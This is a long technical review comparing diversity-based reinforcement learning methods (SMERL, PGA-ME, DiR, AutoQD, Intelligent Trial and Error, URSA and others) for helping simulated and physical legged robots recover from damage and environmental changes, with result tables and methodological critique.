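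Plain MAP-Elites filled about as much of its behaviour map as PGA-ME, but with weaker policies, and its best ant scored only 425. It lost at most 20% of its return across the whole range of gravity, while most other methods lost at least 70% at the extremes. But after a 20% loss that ant would score 340, which is less than the 513 that a policy starting at 1,710 would score after losing 70%. A robot that barely walks has little return to lose, so the percentage it keeps is a poor measure of how useful it is.

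Under changes of less than 50%, MAP-Elites and its variant with learned descriptors did worse than the other methods on every task. Their broad coverage did not make up for the poor quality of their policies. When Chalumeau and colleagues used the diversity rewards without any task reward, the resulting strategies did very badly under perturbation, but they had also been poor before it, with the best ant scoring about 220.

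SMERL's near-optimality constraint helped under small changes but could hurt under large ones. When Chalumeau and colleagues changed the strength of the ant's leg by less than 25%, SMERL with DIAYN's reward beat the plain sum by a wide margin. The plain sum did better when they weakened the leg by more than 60%, and the two were about equal when they strengthened it by more than 60%.

This result fits the earlier argument that a strict constraint can discard gaits that become useful only after serious damage. It doesn't establish a general rule, because plain sums also gave results that varied more between training runs. Zahavy and colleagues found that fixed weights were less robust than a well-tuned gate, though they used a different diversity reward.

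Some perturbations improved the robots' performance. In low gravity, or with stronger motors in one leg, some methods had a policy that scored higher than any of their policies had in the original environment. A large change in a physical setting therefore doesn't necessarily make the task much harder.

### Why the repertoires did better

PGA-ME's advantage under extreme changes may come from its diversity, but the mutual-information methods had far fewer strategies to choose from. Chalumeau and colleagues ran each learned strategy 100 times in the changed environment and picked the one with the highest median return. This takes 102,400 episodes for a full repertoire of 1,024 policies, compared with 500 for five strategies.

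Chalumeau and colleagues call the test few-shot because it involves no retraining, but it uses far more trials than a physical robot could attempt. The experiment shows that a large repertoire often contains a policy that still works. It does not show that a robot could find that policy in time, or how PGA-ME would perform if it could keep only five policies.

The methods also took very different numbers of simulator steps. In two hours on the same kind of graphics processor, the mutual-information methods took about 10 million steps, PGA-ME took 180 million and MAP-Elites took 1.6 billion. Giving each method the same computing time is fair when the simulator is fast and computing time is limited, but it would be unfair to the mutual-information methods if each step had to come from a real robot.

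PGA-ME had another advantage in its behaviour descriptor, the share of time each foot touches the ground. This descriptor leads it to find gaits that put little weight on one leg, which are what a robot needs when that leg fails. The mutual-information methods had no comparable guidance on the running tasks.

The version of PGA-ME that learned its own descriptor had no hint either. It did almost as well as ordinary PGA-ME overall, but its percentage losses were similar to those of the mutual-information methods. Some of PGA-ME's resilience may therefore come from a designer's good choice of gait descriptor.

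The evidence for large repertoires is weaker when the goal moves. Chalumeau and colleagues trained a simulated ant to reach one point in a maze, then moved the goal to ten other places. The two quality-diversity methods that used gradients did only about as well as methods trained on a plain sum of rewards, even though the quality-diversity methods had explored much more of the maze during training.

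In the original maze, the mutual-information methods had also found an unintended solution that an ordinary agent did not, which was to have the ant jump over a wall. The jump may also have helped with some of the moved goals, since an ant that can cross walls needs fewer separate routes.

### Counting the policies that still work

*AutoQD* counts how many policies in each population still succeed as the friction or the mass of a two-legged walker changes, because a robot needs only one working strategy but can find one more easily when several work. A policy succeeds if it earns at least a set share of the best return that any method achieved in the original environment.

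At a threshold of 90%, AutoQD's population consistently contained a larger number of successful policies than the others as the mass changed. At 70%, it usually came second to LSTM-Aurora, a quality-diversity method that learns descriptors from whole trajectories. The results were similar when friction changed, except that LSTM-Aurora lost its lead when friction rose above about three times the normal level.

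These counts strongly favour large populations. Two of the six methods, including SMERL, trained only ten policies each, so they could have at most ten successes, while AutoQD's behaviour map has room for 10,000 policies. For a robot that tries policies at random, the share that succeeds matters more than the number. The robot needs about 50 attempts on average to find a working policy if 100 out of 5,000 work, but only about four if two out of ten work.

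AutoQD's strength after the changes was a few exceptionally good policies rather than a high share of successful ones. Its policies had a lower average return than those of several other methods. The paper's standard is only that some policies still work, which is reasonable if the robot can predict which ones will or has time for a long search.

*AutoQD* also tracks the best policy of each population as the changes grow, and sums its return over the whole range. The table below gives these totals next to each method's best return in the original environment. The effective number of behaviours measures diversity, counting near-copies as one.

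| Method | Best original return | Effective number of behaviours | Total return as friction changes | Total return as mass changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 239 | 12.2 | 1,430 | 296 |
| Aurora | 254 | 2.9 | 1,309 | 261 |
| LSTM-Aurora | 251 | 3.4 | 1,226 | 272 |
| DvD-ES | 196 | 1.1 | 1,204 | 114 |
| SMERL | 191 | 5.5 | 496 | 71 |
| Hand-designed descriptors | 7 | 1.6 | 30 | 13 |

AutoQD scored about 9% higher than the next-best method in both tests. Aurora and LSTM-Aurora scored slightly higher than it did in the original environment, so AutoQD's lead is not simply a result of better policies there. But the error bars measure variation between test episodes, not between training runs, so the 9% lead might not hold if the methods were trained again.

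The method with hand-designed descriptors came last because its best policy had hardly learned to walk, scoring only 7 in the original environment. Its low totals are therefore not evidence that its policies were fragile.

DvD-ES is the most informative comparison because it comes close to a single-policy baseline. It trains ten policies together and rewards them for being different, but here they behaved almost identically. Its total was 84% of AutoQD's under changes in friction but only 38% under changes in mass. SMERL's ten strategies were much more varied than those of DvD-ES, yet they did worse in both tests.

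These methods differ in many ways besides diversity, including how they train their policies, so the table can't isolate the effect of diversity. It does show that a more varied population isn't always more robust. It also suggests that one good policy can cope with a wide range of friction, and that alternative policies can help more when mass changes.

### How the gain depends on the size of the change

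Having several strategies helps most when a change is large enough to make the usual one fail but small enough that another still works. The push strength needed for this depends on the robot. The table shows the highest return among SMERL's five strategies in one published training run, for the same series of pushes on two robots.

| Force of the push | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 894 | 664 |
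| 30 | 884 | 672 |
| 50 | 788 | 668 |
| 70 | 514 | 630 |
| 90 | 122 | 635 |

Under a push with a force of 90, the hopper's best strategy kept 96% of the original return, while the walker's kept only 14%. The hopper needed an alternative, because the strategy that had been best without a push scored only 191. The same push was too strong for all five of the walker's strategies.

The cheetah withstood much stronger forces, but under a force of 900, choosing between strategies also hardly mattered. Its best strategy scored −1,238, compared with about −1,500 for a cheetah that never left its starting point.

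The average benefit of diversity therefore depends on which changes the experimenter includes. A study that applies mostly mild or mostly extreme changes will find little benefit. This could explain why Zahavy and colleagues found no gain under small perturbations, while Chalumeau and colleagues found the clearest differences between methods near the ends of the range they tested. A curve of return against severity is more useful than one average.

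A strength of 50% also means different things for different perturbations, so the severity scales cannot be used to compare how much diversity helps with each kind of change. A better scale would be the share of return that an ordinary policy loses, but measuring this requires a single-policy baseline, which two of the four studies left out.

All four studies also use a small group of tasks. In every perturbation test except the maze, a legged robot has to stand or move forward. The policies read the positions and speeds of the robot's parts directly from the simulator instead of using camera images, and no test involves handling objects. Every robot except the ant moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways.

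## Whether the gain comes from difference or from having several policies

Robots with a diverse set of strategies often do better after a change than robots with one policy, but any set of several policies is more likely to include one that still works. For example, DOMiNO's 1.5- to 2-fold advantage over a single policy reflects its ten policies and hundred trials as well as its diversity reward.

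### Differences that arise by accident

Ten identical policies are no more robust than one, so a set of independently trained policies can help only if its members differ. The dispute is over whether deliberate differences protect an agent better than the accidental ones that come from random starting weights and random experience.

Accidental differences between policies may not show until conditions change. *Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* describes an environment with redundant state features, where any of several subsets is enough to choose good actions. One policy might estimate a robot's speed from its joints and another from the movement of its torso. The robot could walk identically under both policies in training, but if the joint sensors became noisy, only the policy that relied on them would fail. A diversity reward based on visited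 states does not reward this kind of difference.

Having several policies can also help when there is time to retrain them. *DEFT* (Adebola, Sharma and Shivakumar, 2022) trains a group of policies with a bonus for acting differently from one another, then retrains them in a changed environment. Some members adapt faster than others, so an engineer can retrain them all in parallel and keep the fastest. Adebola and colleagues attribute this benefit simply to having a group, and it would remain without the bonus.

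The two effects can be written as separate terms. Let $R_1$ be the return of one ordinary policy after a change. Let $R_n$ be the return of the policy that the trials select from $n$ policies trained without a diversity reward, and $D_n$ the same for $n$ diverse policies. Then

$$D_n - R_1 = (R_n - R_1) + (D_n - R_n)$$

The first bracket is the gain from having several policies and the trials to choose among them. The second is the effect of the diversity reward, which can be negative. In the cheetah experiment from *Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, one ordinary policy had an average return of 7,697. Using five independently trained policies and five trials raised the return by 1,713. Rewarding the five policies for being different then lowered it by 296, perhaps because the reward made some of them worse at the task.

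With the same number of trials, the line of policies beat the independent set by 1,003. Training the line encourages different weights rather than different behaviour, so this result supports diversity in weights, which most diversity methods don't aim for.

### Five settings of one network

Kumar and colleagues compared SMERL with a control, a latent-conditioned policy with five values of $z$ that learned from the task reward alone, without a diversity reward. Both had five trials and trained for as many steps as one ordinary policy. The control beat the ordinary policy in eight of the nine combinations of robot and perturbation, all except the cheetah facing an obstacle. SMERL did at least as well as the control in all nine, which Kumar and colleagues take as evidence that diversity matters in addition to the number of policies.

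Five settings of one network are a weaker control than five separately trained policies. The task reward does not encourage the network to use $z$, so its five settings may behave almost identically. In the open square, ordinary training produced almost only straight paths, even with six values of $z$. Separate networks with different random starts might have varied more. The comparison therefore suggests that SMERL makes better use of one shared network, though with only three training runs, luck may account for some of its lead. It does not show whether SMERL's strategies are better than five separately trained policies. Separate training would also have needed five times as much experience, so SMERL would have a practical advantage even if the results were equal.

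### When switching strategies mattered

Kumar and colleagues also published the returns of all five SMERL strategies from one training run under six perturbations, each at five strengths. These returns show how much the agent gained by switching away from the strategy that performed best in training.

| Test | Strengths at which another strategy was best | Largest gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
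| Cheetah, obstacle | 0 of 5 | None |
| Cheetah, push | 4 of 5 | −670 to −284 |
| Walker, obstacle | 3 of 5 | 500 to 614 |
| Walker, push | 2 of 5 | 35 to 122 |
| Hopper, obstacle | 3 of 5 | 514 to 632 |
| Hopper, push | 2 of 5 | 191 to 635 |

In 16 of the 30 cases, the best strategy in training remained the best. The obstacles hardly affected the cheetah's best strategy, which scored −72 without an obstacle and between −74 and −68 with one. If SMERL had an advantage on this test in this run, it came from one good strategy and not from having alternatives.

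The hopper gained most from switching, but under the strongest push, only the strategy that had been best in training failed. The other four scored between 547 and 635. When four out of five strategies work, a set does not need to be very diverse to include one of them. If separately trained policies each had the same 80% chance of withstanding the push, and failed independently, a set of two would include at least one that withstood it 96% of the time.

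The cheetah's results under a push of 500 are better evidence that a varied set helps. One strategy scored −284, the next best −528, and the other three between −670 and −1,196, so an agent needed that particular strategy to do well.

Some of the differences between strategies may be due to chance timing. One walking strategy scored 875 under a push of 10, 243 under a push of 30 and 656 under a push of 50. A stronger push should not make walking easier, so the result probably depends on details such as where the legs are when the push begins. Two copies of the same gait, slightly out of step, could then have very different returns. A set of near-copies might pass such a test even though they would look alike to an observer.

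Kumar and colleagues did not publish the corresponding returns for the five settings trained without a diversity reward, so we cannot tell whether SMERL's strategies varied more in their responses to the perturbations than strategies trained without that reward.

### Choosing which behaviour may differ

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation*, made the comparison with policies trained separately. They also introduced Diversity in Regulation (DiR), a method that lets a designer choose which parts of a robot's behaviour may vary. They were concerned that an unrestricted diversity reward can fill a set with useless strategies. For example, a four-legged robot that must cross varied terrain needs several ways of walking, and learning to roll on the ground would not help it.

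DiR uses an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes two consecutive states and predicts the action between them. Usually only one set of motor commands would turn the first complete state into the second, so a prediction from complete states has little uncertainty. When a filter $f$ hides part of each state, several actions may fit what remains. With a two-jointed arm, for example, the shoulder angle alone is not enough to work out what the elbow motor did. Xu and colleagues checked this on a simulated walker and found that the predictions became more spread out as they hid more of the state.

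DiR encourages policies to differ in what its filter hides. For the walker, the filter hides the positions and speeds of the right leg's joints but keeps those of the left leg and the movement of the torso. A new policy can earn a bonus by moving its right leg differently from earlier policies. It earns less by changing its left-leg commands, because the visible movement of the left leg already explains most of them.

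DiR trains one policy at a time:

1. **Train the first policy** on the task reward alone. Use its experience to train an inverse dynamics model, $T_1(a \mid f(s), f(s'))$.
2. **Train the next policy** on the task reward plus a bonus for actions that the earlier models find hard to predict. The earlier models stay fixed.
3. **Train a model of the new policy** on that policy's experience.
4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3** until the set is large enough.

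The reward for policy $k$ is

$$r_k = r + \frac{\alpha}{k-1}\sum_{i<k} -\log T_i\bigl(a \mid f(s), f(s')\bigr)$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $\alpha$ here sets the size of the bonus. Actions are continuous, so $T_i$ gives a probability density. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05 for the walker. With one earlier policy, an action with a density of 0.1 then earns a bonus of about 0.12, while a predictable action with a density of 2 costs about 0.03.

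DiR trains its policies one after another, so the designer doesn't have to choose their number in advance. But the bonus is an average over all earlier policies, so the tenth policy could copy one of the first nine and still earn a bonus for differing from the other eight. DOMiNO avoids this by measuring each policy's distance to its nearest neighbour. DiR's bonus also partly rewards randomness, because random actions are hard to predict. Xu and colleagues accept this because they don't want to discourage exploration.

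DiR has no near-optimality constraint. It relies on a small bonus and a well-chosen filter to keep the policies good at the task.

### Ten policies trained separately

Xu and colleagues compared four ways of producing ten policies: DiR, SMERL, DvD and ordinary training from ten different random starts. DvD scores a population by the determinant of a matrix of pairwise similarities. For two policies with a similarity of 0.5, the determinant is $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$, and for two identical policies it is zero. They trained each policy for two million steps and repeated every experiment eight times.

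They first measured diversity in the original environment with a determinant-based score computed from the policies' behaviour in 2,000 states. On the ant, the walker and a small four-legged robot called Minitaur, the independent set scored within one point of both SMERL and DvD, with all three scoring between 71 and 82. SMERL was clearly more diverse than the independent set only on the hopper, where it scored 63.2 compared with 57.8. DiR scored highest on all four robots, 1.3 to 2.9 points above the next-best method.

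Rewarding difference therefore often produced no more measured difference than random starts did. The near-identical DvD-ES policies in *AutoQD* are another example. The independent set's good diversity score need not conflict with the near-identical footfalls of Hedayatian and colleagues' independently trained robots, because the two studies used different measures, and policies with similar footfalls can still choose different actions in the same state.

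In the adaptation tests, Xu and colleagues disabled a joint or motor, or zeroed the position readings from one leg. They ran each of the ten policies for 20 episodes and reported the return of the best policy. The table gives averages and spreads across the eight training runs.

| Change | Independent set | DvD | SMERL | DiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, broken leg | 2,868 ± 315 | 2,678 ± 268 | 2,308 ± 221 | 3,060 ± 199 |
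| Walker, broken foot | 1,006 ± 1 | 1,016 ± 16 | 1,010 ± 7 | 1,342 ± 410 |
| Ant, broken ankle | 1,119 ± 198 | 1,095 ± 208 | 1,177 ± 220 | 1,365 ± 312 |
| Ant, broken hip | 2,222 ± 460 | 1,998 ± 422 | 2,148 ± 642 | 2,534 ± 276 |
| Minitaur, failed motors | 2.6 ± 1.3 | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 2.7 ± 1.7 | 3.1 ± 1.2 |
| Ant, leg 1 sensors | 1,882 ± 258 | 1,910 ± 196 | 1,807 ± 249 | 2,210 ± 408 |
| Ant, leg 2 sensors | 1,471 ± 233 | 1,675 ± 307 | 1,398 ± 342 | 1,295 ± 237 |
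| Ant, leg 3 sensors | 1,899 ± 323 | 1,889 ± 183 | 1,854 ± 269 | 1,976 ± 260 |
| Ant, leg 4 sensors | 1,916 ± 350 | 2,243 ± 250 | 2,089 ± 436 | 2,502 ± 308 |
| Walker, left leg sensors | 2,566 ± 469 | 2,346 ± 423 | 2,152 ± 547 | 2,646 ± 586 |
| Walker, right leg sensors | 2,842 ± 316 | 2,612 ± 237 | 2,502 ± 225 | 2,718 ± 356 |

The independent set scored higher than SMERL in seven of these eleven tests and higher than DvD in six. On the walker with a broken leg, it scored 560 higher than SMERL. If the spreads are standard deviations, this difference is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

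Xu and colleagues also trained a single ordinary policy, which did significantly worse than the sets of ten on damaged robots. They take this as evidence that diversity-driven methods are effective, but the independent set, which had no diversity reward, beat the single policy too. The result is better evidence for the benefit of having ten policies and 200 trial episodes. In addition, the single policy had only a tenth of the training experience of a whole set.

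The evidence is stronger for DiR, which beat the independent set in nine of the eleven tests, but its lead in any single test is uncertain. It led by 192, or about 1.5 standard errors, on the walker with a broken leg, and by 0.8 to 2.3 standard errors across the five damage tests. DiR led in all five, which makes luck less likely, but the results are not independent because tests on the same robot reuse the same trained policies.

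Some of DiR's advantage after damage may also come from better policies rather than from a better choice of alternatives. In further tests, Xu and colleagues varied the friction and mass of the robots' legs or feet, and DiR already did better when these had their original values. They suggest that its fixed models give a steadier bonus than those of SMERL and DvD, which keep changing as all the policies learn together. That cannot explain a lead over the independent set, which has no bonus.

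The two rival diversity methods, SMERL and DvD, were probably not at their best either. Xu and colleagues trained everything with proximal policy optimization (PPO), but used the SMERL settings that Kumar and colleagues had chosen for a different training algorithm, soft actor-critic. *Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* left SMERL out of its comparisons because SMERL's gate depends on the return of a whole episode, which makes it awkward to use with PPO. Xu and colleagues tuned DvD's bonus but replaced the determinant with a pairwise reward that takes less computation. Their published formula gives the highest reward when two policies act alike, which is presumably a misprint.

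They also do not mention scoring the selected policy again on fresh episodes. If ten policies were equally good and each was scored on 20 episodes, the highest average return would exceed the true average by about a third of the standard deviation of a single episode's return. This affects all the sets of ten about equally, so it matters mainly for the comparison with the single policy.

### Differences in the part that breaks

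DiR's most distinctive result is on the walker with a broken foot, where it averaged 1,342 and the other three methods scored just over 1,000. In the standard version of the task, this robot earns about 1,000 by staying upright for 1,000 steps without going anywhere. Xu and colleagues report that only DiR found a better way of moving. Its large spread of 410 suggests that it did so in some training runs but not others.

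The walker's filter encouraged policies to differ in how they moved the right leg, and both damage tests disabled a joint in that leg. A set of policies that includes gaits that put little weight on the right leg has a good chance of surviving such damage. Xu and colleagues did not test damage to the left leg, so their results don't show whether DiR's gaits all depended on it.

DiR's advantage on the walker may therefore depend on the designer making a good guess about what would break, which diversity training is supposed to make unnecessary. Choosing a filter requires less foresight than simulating the damage, because the designer names a body part without specifying how it will fail. But every filter in the experiments hid information about leg movement, and every perturbation affected the legs or feet. The methods might have ranked differently if the perturbation had been a heavier torso.

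A single sensor failure can weaken a whole set of policies, even if they move differently, when they all rely on that sensor. When the ant lost the position readings from its second leg, DiR scored 1,295, the lowest of the four methods, although it scored highest for each of the other legs. Xu and colleagues suggest that its policies relied on the second leg's readings to choose their actions. The filter hides information only from the inverse dynamics models. The policies still receive the full state, so all ten can learn to rely on the same sensor even as they learn to move differently.

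The hopper has only one leg, so its policies cannot shift their weight to another. With a broken foot, DiR, SMERL and DvD all scored within one point of 1,000. With a broken leg, DvD averaged 2,799, DiR 2,588 and SMERL 2,194, with spreads of more than 600. DiR's deliberate differences therefore gave it no clear advantage on the hopper. But in one published DiR set of ten policies, one scored 3,130 with the broken leg, another scored 2,108, and none of the rest scored more than about 1,030, so an agent with only one of those policies would probably have done badly.

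Adebola and colleagues' experiments fit the same pattern, although they involved further training after the environment changed. The researchers trained two walkers on a floor with good grip, one that hopped mainly on one leg and one that used both, and then made the floor much more slippery. A controller that learned to choose between the two fixed policies never scored more than 400. An ordinary policy that continued training on the slippery floor reached 1,000 after about 150 rounds.

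Adebola and colleagues' ants varied in a more useful way. The original task rewarded running in any direction, and four policies learned to run in different directions or in circles. Adebola and colleagues then rewarded only one direction, or running left through a simple maze. The ants already differed in direction, which was what the new reward changed. A new policy was trained with a penalty for straying too far from whichever of the four it most resembled. This policy often learned much faster than one trained from scratch or one of the original four after retraining.

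## How damaged physical robots use a store of behaviours

A physical robot with a broken leg has time for perhaps a dozen attempts, whereas Chalumeau and colleagues could run every stored policy a hundred times in simulation. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a repertoire of about 13,000 gaits and a search method, Intelligent Trial and Error, that usually found a workable gait within ten trials. The method needs so few trials because each one also updates its predictions of how well similar gaits will work.

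### Building the repertoire in simulation

The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers set the size and timing of each leg's movements in a gait. Cully and colleagues did most of the search beforehand, on a simulated, undamaged robot. Their behaviour descriptor is the share of time that each of the six legs touches the ground. They rounded each share to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells, and used MAP-Elites to keep the fastest gait found for each cell.

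The search tested 40 million gaits and took two weeks on a 16-core computer, but it has to run only once for each robot design. It filled about 83% of the cells, with gaits that averaged 0.22 m/s. When Cully and colleagues generated gaits at random instead, they filled 55% of the cells, and the average speed was 0.06 m/s.

### Learning about many gaits from one trial

The search begins when the robot's speed drops by more than a set amount, and it doesn't require a diagnosis of the damage. The robot starts from the simulated speeds and corrects them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the speed of every gait, including those the robot has not tried, and gives an uncertainty for each prediction.

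Let $P(x)$ be the simulated speed of gait $x$. After $t$ trials, the predicted speed on the damaged robot is

$$\mu_t(x) = P(x) + \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{m} - \mathbf{p})$$

The vector $\mathbf{m}$ lists the speeds measured in the trials and $\mathbf{p}$ lists the simulated speeds of the same gaits, so $\mathbf{m} - \mathbf{p}$ is the simulator's error in each trial. The vector $\mathbf{k}$ holds the similarity between $x$ and each tested gait, and the matrix $K$ holds the similarities among the tested gaits, plus a small allowance for measurement noise. Two gaits count as similar if they use the six legs in similar proportions.

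Suppose the simulator predicts 0.40 m/s for gait A, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.10 m/s. The prediction for A falls by 0.30. Gait B has a similarity of 0.5 to A, so its prediction falls by half as much, from 0.36 to 0.21. Gait C uses the legs quite differently, so its prediction stays at 0.32, and the robot will probably try it next. If A failed because it relied on the broken leg, the robot has learned to avoid many other gaits that rely on that leg.

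The robot chooses the gait with the highest value of $\mu_t(x) + \kappa\sigma_t(x)$, where $\sigma_t(x)$ is the uncertainty and $\kappa$ sets how much the search favours uncertain gaits. Cully and colleagues used a small $\kappa$ of 0.05 for the walking robot because most of the exploration had already happened in simulation.

The search stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed the model still predicts for any gait. If C reaches 0.25 m/s and the highest remaining prediction is 0.27 m/s, the robot keeps C. The search can therefore end with a slow gait if the model predicts that every alternative is slow too. Cully and colleagues also set a limit of 20 trials, which the robot reached in only 2 of 240 runs.

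The search also depends on how many other gaits' predictions change after each trial. With the chosen setting, one trial noticeably changed the predictions for about 10% of the repertoire. When a trial changed no predictions for neighbouring gaits, the search rarely finished within 20 trials. When it changed the predictions for 80% of the repertoire, the search was faster but could rule out good gaits along with bad ones.

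### Recovery on the physical robots

Cully and colleagues tested the robot in six conditions, with 40 runs in each. The table compares the median speed after the search with the speed of a standard hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two groups of three.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | After the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
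| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

When the robot was damaged, the search took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds, and 90% of runs took between 3 and 16 trials. The robot then walked at 53% to 75% of its undamaged speed, while the hand-designed gait kept about a fifth of its speed or less.

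The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it was slower even on the undamaged robot and was not adapted through trials. A fairer single-policy baseline would be the gait that was fastest in simulation, which the robot always tries first. The search rarely ended with that gait, since about 95% of the runs with damage went on to at least a third trial. But the main comparison does not include that gait's speed on each damaged robot.

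The same method helped an eight-jointed robot arm drop a ball into a bin when some of its joints were stuck or misaligned. The arm's repertoire held more than 11,000 ways of positioning the gripper. The experiment covered 14 kinds of damage, with 15 runs for each. For 12 of them, the arm got within 5 cm of the bin's centre in every run, usually in fewer than 11 trials. For the other two, it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs. Cully and colleagues attribute these failures to the repertoire lacking the postures the arm needed.

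### What the repertoire contributes

Cully and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to find out which parts mattered. They ran these tests in simulation because months of physical tests would have repeatedly worn out or broken the robot. In each test, the simulated robot was missing one of its six legs. The table gives the median speed of the best gait found.

| Gaits searched | Search method | After 17 trials (m/s) | After 150 trials (m/s) |
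|---|---|---|---|
| Repertoire | Gaussian process with simulated speeds | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Repertoire | Random choice | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Repertoire | Gaussian process without simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Repertoire | Local search | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| All 36 numbers | Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| All 36 numbers | Local search | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The repertoire made more difference than the search method. With 17 trials, picking stored gaits at random gave a speed of 0.21 m/s, compared with 0.04 m/s for the better of the two searches without a repertoire. The Gaussian process added 0.05 m/s, but only when it started from the simulated speeds. It mainly saved trials, since random choice needed 150 to reach the speed that the full method reached in 17.

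These results don't show how much of the benefit came from the gaits being different. The searches without a repertoire started from random settings, so they had no good gait to begin with, whereas every stored gait was the fastest of its kind found in 40 million attempts. A better test would start from the single fastest gait and use the 17 trials to adjust it. Another would search a set of gaits that separate runs had optimised for speed alone.

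Zhang (2026), in *Nine Trials to Recover*, comes close to the first of these tests, though with simulated soft robots. Each robot is a small grid of blocks, some of which expand and contract in a regular rhythm. Zhang disabled 20% of these active blocks and used a Gaussian process to adjust the timing of the rhythms, starting from the robot's original gait without a repertoire. Each robot had nine trials for each of two damage patterns.

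With whichever pattern gave the smaller gain, 69 of 75 robots travelled farther than they did with their original gait after damage, by half a metre on average. Part of this success rate arises because the robot keeps its original gait if no trial beats it, so it can never score a loss. The search also beat random timings given the same nine trials. A robot with one adequate gait can therefore recover a good deal of performance through a few well-chosen trials, without stored alternatives, at least if it has a soft body and crawls on flat ground. A rigid robot that has lost a leg may need a gait too different from its original one to reach through small adjustments.

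The foot-contact descriptor could also have favoured the repertoire, as it may have done for PGA-ME. When the robot lost a leg, the search found good gaits among those that used that leg least. However, Cully and colleagues got similar results in simulation with six descriptors drawn at random from a list of 63 that included body tilt, energy use and the angle of the lower legs. The method therefore does not seem to depend on anticipating leg damage, although many of the 63 descriptors described individual legs.

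### A repertoire learned on a real robot

In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) built a repertoire without a simulator. Their method, URSA, learned from five hours of movement by a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. URSA extends Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic and trains one policy with a latent input $z$ that specifies a kind of movement.

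A second network compresses the robot's joint angles and body height into two numbers, which serve as the behaviour descriptor. The policy learns to move forward as fast as possible while keeping its average descriptor close to $z$ and its body upright. Most of this training uses a learned model that predicts the results of the robot's actions, which reduces how much the physical robot has to move. URSA's target is 512 distinct strategies.

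Grillotti and colleagues compared URSA with two methods built on the same learning system. DayDreamer learns a single policy, so it is close to a baseline with equal training, which most studies of damaged robots leave out. DOMiNiC learns eight strategies and, like DOMiNO, requires each to earn at least 90% of the best return. After damage, URSA was given eight trials, the same number as DOMiNiC's strategies, guided by the search method of Cully and colleagues.

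| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulation, nine kinds of damage, five training runs | URSA best in five |
| Simulation, failed upper-leg joints | URSA better than DOMiNiC and DayDreamer |
| Simulation, failure of whole legs | DOMiNiC better than URSA |
| Physical robot, five kinds of damage, two training runs | URSA best in three |

URSA's strategies covered four times as wide a range of average joint angles as those of the other methods. This breadth seems to have helped when one joint failed and the rest of the leg could still move, but less so when whole legs failed, perhaps because URSA's strategies share one network and many of them rely on the same legs. Grillotti and colleagues list this as a limitation. It would mean that a single fault can disable many of the 512 strategies at once.

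A large repertoire also has drawbacks that a small set avoids. Eight trials cover only 1.6% of URSA's strategies but all of DOMiNiC's. Grillotti and colleagues ran all of URSA's strategies in simulation to find its best possible result, but this was impractical on the physical robot. URSA also devotes training to strategies that barely move the robot, because it does not prioritise faster ones.

The result for whole legs seems to conflict with Chalumeau and colleagues' finding that a near-optimality constraint hurt a simulated ant's performance when one leg became very weak. But that study gave both methods five strategies and ample trials, whereas Grillotti and colleagues compared 512 strategies with 8 under a tight limit on trials. When trials are scarce, a few strong strategies may be more useful than many of uneven quality, even if the larger set contains a better one.

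On the physical robot, URSA beat DayDreamer except when the back right leg failed. URSA also had the higher return before any damage, so part of its lead came from walking better overall. The eight trials may explain another part, and the experiment had no independently trained set as a control. Two training runs are too few for firm conclusions about any one kind of damage.

### Choosing trials when the robot cannot be reset

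In most of these tests, each gait starts from a similar position. A robot working without help must start each trial where the last one ended, perhaps leaning over or facing the wrong way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes an earlier method for this situation, Reset-free Trial and Error. This method also starts from a MAP-Elites repertoire, but it learns a model of the damaged robot and uses it to search ahead through sequences of actions.

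*Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) studied the problem that a gait may look good in a short trial but fail soon afterwards. The experiments used a simulated six-legged robot that could lose a whole leg, lose the lower part of a leg, or have a leg lock in place.

1. **Before deployment,** run gaits repeatedly on damaged simulated robots and train a model to predict how well each gait lasts.
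2. **After damage,** rank 24 candidate gaits by a cautious estimate, which subtracts some of the model's uncertainty from its prediction.
3. **Try the top gait** for 0.75 seconds, and for another 0.75 seconds if it works, then update the predictions.
4. **Run the best gait found so far** for 0.75 seconds, then start the next trial from wherever the robot now is.
5. **Stop** after ten trials, or earlier if the results are poor, and use the best gait.

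The cautious estimate subtracts uncertainty from the prediction, whereas Cully and colleagues add it so that the robot tries unfamiliar gaits. Adding it makes sense when a bad trial wastes only a few seconds. If the robot is not reset between trials, a bad trial can also leave it in a worse position for the next one. When Kim removed the penalty for uncertainty in a smaller test, the quality of the final gait fell by 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1.

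That scale combines speed, straightness, energy use and stability, each compared with an undamaged robot. The main test had 108 tasks, which paired each of 36 combinations of damage, friction and timing with three sets of candidate gaits. Kim compared the method with a Gaussian-process search modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error and with a robot that kept its original gait.

| Kim's method compared with | Final quality | Share of tasks with a very poor final gait | Average quality including trials |
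|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process search | +0.106 | −27.8 points | +0.044 |
| Keeping the original gait | +0.086 | −17.6 points | +0.009 |

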